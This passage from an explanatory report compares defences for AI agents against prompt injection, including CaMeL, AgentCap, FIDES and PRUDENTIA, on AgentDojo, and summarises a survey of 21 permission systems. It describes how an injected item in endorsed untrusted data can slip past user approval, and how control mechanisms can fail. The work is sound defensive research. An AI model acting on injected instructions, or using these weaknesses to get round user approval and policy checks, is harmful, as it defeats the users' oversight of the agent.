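With the policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. Each percentage comes from only 16 tasks, attempted three times, so the true rates could be quite different. But the drop of about 30 points is large, and it doesn't include any loss from separating the two models, because they were separated in both columns.

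*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on more of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half. Researchers presenting alternatives to CaMeL made all three comparisons, and adapting someone else's system can make it perform worse. Still, the results are consistent enough that a company should expect its agent to complete substantially fewer tasks if it uses CaMeL's 2025 design unchanged.

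Newer designs seem to reduce task completion less. *AgentCap* (November 2026) authorizes actions through capabilities, the approach that Hardy recommended. On AgentDojo, it lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. The attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4.

### PRUDENTIA and the number of approvals

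Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to designs like CaMeL because an action that needs the user's approval counts as a failure for the protected agent, while the unprotected agent is allowed to act without approval. In practice, many agents ask before taking consequential actions. An agent that tracks labels needs to ask only when an action doesn't comply with a policy, so it can work for longer without interrupting the user.

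Their system, PRUDENTIA, is designed to ask less often. It builds on FIDES, an earlier design similar to CaMeL in which the planning model may choose to read untrusted data. Once it does, it needs the user's approval for consequential actions. PRUDENTIA tells the planning model what the policies are, so that it can look for a way to finish the task that complies with them. Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, all using OpenAI's o3-mini:

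| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same, with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

The improvement over FIDES was larger with another model, o4-mini. PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

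PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole piece of untrusted data. For example, if an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions, and the agent then treats the list as trusted. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user misses it, the agent will trust that too.

Kolluri and colleagues counted how often the agents would have needed approval. They assumed, without testing it with people, that users would approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones. That is optimistic, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers approved.

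### Michael and Roesner's survey of 21 systems

Besides testing commercial products, Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users set their own permissions for agents. They identified three aims that recur across this work:

- **Little effort for users.** Twelve systems let people write rules in plain language or predict what they would want.
- **Formally defined policies.** Eleven express permissions precisely, for example as labels or as statements in logic.
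- **Deterministic enforcement.** Twelve enforce permissions through ordinary code or the user's own decision, without relying on a model's judgment.

Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three, but that AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest. PRUDENTIA has formal policies and deterministic enforcement but needs too much from the user. AC4A lets users describe permissions in plain language but doesn't define its resource types formally. Michael and Roesner also don't count its enforcement as deterministic, because developers could use a model inside the functions they supply. The calendar functions in Sharma and Grossman's paper are ordinary code, so whether enforcement is deterministic depends on the application.

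CaMeL isn't among the 21, because it applies the same policies to every user. The program above gives the same result for someone who is happy to email payslips to landlords and for someone who would never do so.

The conclusion that no system achieves all three may be slightly too strong, since the survey lists a system called FORGE under each aim. In FORGE, users write rules in plain language, a model translates them into formal rules, and code enforces the formal rules. If the translation is wrong, the code will enforce a rule the user didn't intend.
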